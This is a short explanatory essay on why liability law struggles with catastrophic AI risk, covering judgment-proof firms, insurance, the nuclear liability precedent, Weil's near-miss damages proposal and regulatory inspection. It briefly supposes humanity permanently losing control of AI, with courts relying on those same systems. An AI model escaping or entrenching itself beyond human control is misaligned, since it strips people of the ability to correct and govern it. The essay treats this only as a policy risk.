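Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the damage they do. This works badly if the damage could exceed everything they own. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans to release a system that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected cost is only $0.5 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't spend more than that on removing the danger, even though removing it would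 be worth up to $10 billion to the world.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for the harm it caused. Making such a company strictly liable wouldn't solve the problem, because it still couldn't pay. Liability would be useless after human extinction, since nobody would be left to bring or hear a case. If people survived but permanently lost control of AI, the courts might depend on the same AI systems whose developers were being sued.

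Compulsory insurance helps somewhat, because an insurer has a reason to inspect the company and charge more if it is careless. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base a price. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. It made operators contribute to a shared fund, which now covers roughly $16 billion of damage from an accident. It also limited their liability beyond that, so the public bears much of the remaining risk.

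The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a fault leads to 99 accidents costing $10 million each for every disaster costing $1 trillion. The company could never pay for the disaster, but courts could make it bear the expected cost by adding about $10 billion to the damages for each small accident. This would give the company a strong reason to correct the fault early. However, the penalty would be about 1,000 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be as much as ten times the harm, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation. It would also do nothing about a fault that caused no smaller accidents before the disaster.

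To make nuclear power stations safe, regulators inspect the reactors and can refuse a licence or order a shutdown before anybody is hurt, rather than relying on lawsuits. If AI developers might cause harm that they could never repair or pay for, governments have the same reason to inspect their work and to stop it when necessary.
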